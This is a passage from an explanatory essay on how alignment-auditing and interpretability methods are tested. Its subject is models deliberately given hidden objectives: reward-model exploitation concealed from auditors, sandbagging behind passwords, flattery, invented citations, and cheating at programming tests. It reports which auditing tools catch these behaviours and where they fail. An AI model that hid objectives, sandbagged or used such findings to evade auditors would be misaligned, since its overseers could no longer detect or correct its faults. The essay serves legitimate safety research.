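| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates the effect from gradients at several points | No significant difference from ACDC |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Trains a mask that switches connections off | Close third |
| Subnetwork probing on whole parts | Trains a mask that switches parts off | Clearly worse than ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004) |
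| Plain attribution patching | Estimates the effect from gradients at one point | Poor |

A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from subnetwork probing on whole parts about 74 per cent of the time. Knowing the correct circuits made this difference visible. An earlier comparison had found little difference between the two methods, but it mostly used circuits that people had worked out by hand, which might have been wrong.

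The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers built the networks. They noticed that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed every test. Small gradients would handicap methods that rely on them. A method could therefore fail here and still work on an ordinary network, although Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on large ones.

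The score also covers only part of an explanation. On the fraction program, a method could get a perfect score by picking out the second and third layers, without showing that one marks x's and the other averages the marks.

### A language model with a planted objective

Nobody can compile a whole language model from a readable program, but researchers can train an existing model to have an objective that they keep secret from its examiners. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a version of Claude and asked four teams to find what was wrong with it.

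The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their biases. Reward models are networks that score a language model's answers during training as a substitute for human judges, and their biases can lead them to give high scores to answers people would not want. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the researchers made up 52 such biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, whether or not it was appropriate.

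Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. Both versions went through three stages:

1. The model trained on invented documents that described the biases.
2. It trained to exploit most of them. The original learned from example answers and then by reinforcement, and the replica learned from pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers.
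3. It trained to resist attempts to make it reveal the objective.

One of the invented biases was against answers admitting that this sort of training might have distorted a model's behaviour, so hiding the objective was also a way to pursue it.

The researchers left five biases out of the second stage. The replica exploited these too, although it had only read about them. This suggests that it learned something more general than 46 separate habits and that the answer key is roughly right.

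Three of the four teams in Marks's game found the objective, and the fourth, which failed, had neither the weights nor the training data. The United Nations University reports that auditors traced unusual activations accompanying the biased answers and linked the answers to training data about the biases. The interpretability audit used a sparse autoencoder that researchers had trained on the invented documents, so its dictionary had an advantage.

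Teams that could read the training data had an advantage they might not have with an objective that a model picked up by accident. Documents about the tastes of reward models nearly state the objective, so an auditor who finds them can guess it without learning anything about the mechanism. The developers of a model with an accidental objective would probably have no such document.

The replication gives a better idea of what activations can add. It used a ready-made sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents. One feature was active when the model exploited a bias by putting a country's population in brackets, recommending a film or urging the user to vote, and it was also active on the documents themselves. But Sheshadri, Gupta and their co-workers already knew the answer when they looked for the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped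 an auditing team.

### What four teams cannot show

The game is weak evidence that auditors need access to a model's internals. Only one team lacked that access, and it may have differed from the others in skill or luck. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be this team. The team that failed had neither the weights nor the training data, so we also can't tell from the game how much each of them helped the others.

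Marks and colleagues found that the model's output sometimes revealed something about reward-model biases, without anyone reading its activations. This happened in 11.4 per cent of samples when they made the model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, and in 1.2 per cent when they made it write the user's next message instead of its own. At those rates, an auditor would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one clue from 20 samples of the first kind or 200 of the second. Auditors would need more control over the text than an ordinary chat window gives them, but they wouldn't need the weights.

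People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so researchers have replaced human teams with language models that act as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that an agent that only held conversations, hundreds in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### Conversation against internals

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly. They trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and a third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender. A separate language model then used various tools to try to guess each secret.

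The most effective tools used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue. Methods that read activations also improved the guesses, but by less. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study of the secret-word model, reported that such methods could reliably extract the word, but that none came close to perfect accuracy, even though the secret was a single token.

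In *AuditBench*, the largest comparison so far, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they trained one model on example conversations and another on invented documents. They then made two versions of each model, trained in different ways not to confess, for a total of 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. An attempt counted as successful if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

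| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from another conversational agent | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

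The helper was another language model that wrote varied prompts and returned all the replies. The three best tools used it, and none of them read activations.

Five tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations and given the same milder training. For models given the stricter training, which penalised confessions directly, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

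One of the behaviours was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one version of this model, the auditor found it in only 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary chat. It succeeded 8 times using a sparse autoencoder, 14 times using a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 times using prefilling with a helper.

These figures measure how well one auditor, Haiku, used the tools, not how much the tools could reveal. In two-thirds of the attempts where Haiku could have supplied raw text, it never did. On a model that cheated at programming problems, the sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of test inputs and outputs, but Haiku kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The tools might rank differently with a more capable auditor.

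The task also favours conversation, because an auditor could get full credit for naming the behaviour without explaining how the network produces it. One can find out that a model flatters people by talking to it. AuditBench therefore doesn't test whether methods that use internals find the right mechanism, a question that Tracr and InterpBench addressed for much smaller networks.

### When the answers give nothing away

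Conversation was much less effective in a game about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One team at the UK's AI Security Institute trained five models, some of which did badly under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones. The institute used "password locking" in those models as a stand-in for deliberate underperformance.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, reading transcripts and prompting the models to confess both failed. The first team had trained its models to imitate weaker ones so closely that their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. A model that fails unless its prompt contains a password resembles the lock with two buttons and a secret sequence, because someone who doesn't know the password sees only failures and can't tell whether the model is locked or weak.

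Probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, were more promising. But the first team then added harmless oddities to some models, such as a habit of using double negatives, which caused false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the auditing team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others.

Training a sandbagging model on a single worked example from the test restored its full performance every time. But the same training also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't show that a model had been sandbagging.

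Together, these studies suggest that auditing a model through conversation works well when a planted behaviour shows up in answers an auditor is likely to ask for, and badly when it doesn't. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports an easy case, in which three of the five models sometimes did harmful work but had not been trained to hide it. One person who read transcripts from an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. In its own summary, the agent identified only one of the three, because the telling examples got lost among thousands of others.

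Including harmless models matters because a method that flags every model would be of little use to a company whose models are mostly harmless. Such a method could still do well on AuditBench, where every model has a planted behaviour and an auditor never has to conclude that a model has none.

### Whether planting makes a fair test

The main objection to all these experiments is that a planted mechanism may differ from one that arises in ordinary training, and might be easier to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and their co-workers cite evidence from Julian Minder and colleagues that training on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. An objective that emerged gradually from a vast range of examples might not leave such a concentrated trace.

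One of AuditBench's successes illustrates the worry. A model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and the auditor discovered this by having the model write users' messages. In those messages, the users claimed to work at Anthropic, as they had in the model's training conversations. The tool had recovered some of the text that the researchers used to plant the behaviour. It might find nothing comparable in a model that became biased in some other way.

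Planted mechanisms can also be harder to find. Researchers train these models specifically not to confess, and a model with an accidental fault may not have had that training. The AI Security Institute's password-locked models didn't need to reason about when to sandbag. The institute points out that a model which really decided to sandbag probably would, and that this reasoning might make it easier to detect.

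Lindner and colleagues reply that, for compiled networks, passing such a test is only "a minimum bar". If a method can't find a mechanism in an unusually simple network, it is unlikely to do better on a real one. That is reasonable if the planted mechanism is easier to find than a real one. But if planting makes the task harder, failure is much weaker evidence that the method would fail on ordinary models.

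A better response is to plant the same thing in several ways and check whether the results hold, which so far they often don't. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, a gap of 29 points. The best tool improved on ordinary chat by 22.5 points, so how researchers planted a behaviour mattered more than which tool the auditor had. The replica of Marks's model had the same objective as the original, but the third-person technique that revealed something in 11.4 per cent of samples from the original revealed almost nothing in the replica.

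Researchers can also set standards for the models themselves. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) requires that a model keep withholding what it knows under the usual techniques. Otherwise a method's success shows only that the model hid its knowledge poorly. The model must also still have the knowledge, or researchers would blame a method for failing to recover something that training had erased. For two of their models, Cywiński and colleagues mixed the examples that taught the secret with ten times as many unrelated conversations to avoid leaving tell-tale traces.

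None of these measures shows how well a method would work on a fault that nobody planted. Anthropic says its conversational agent also found behaviours in Claude 4 that the company described when it released the model, including a "spiritual bliss" state. This is evidence that the agent can find behaviours that arose in ordinary training. But nobody has a complete list of Claude 4's unwanted behaviours, so we can't tell what proportion of them the agent missed.
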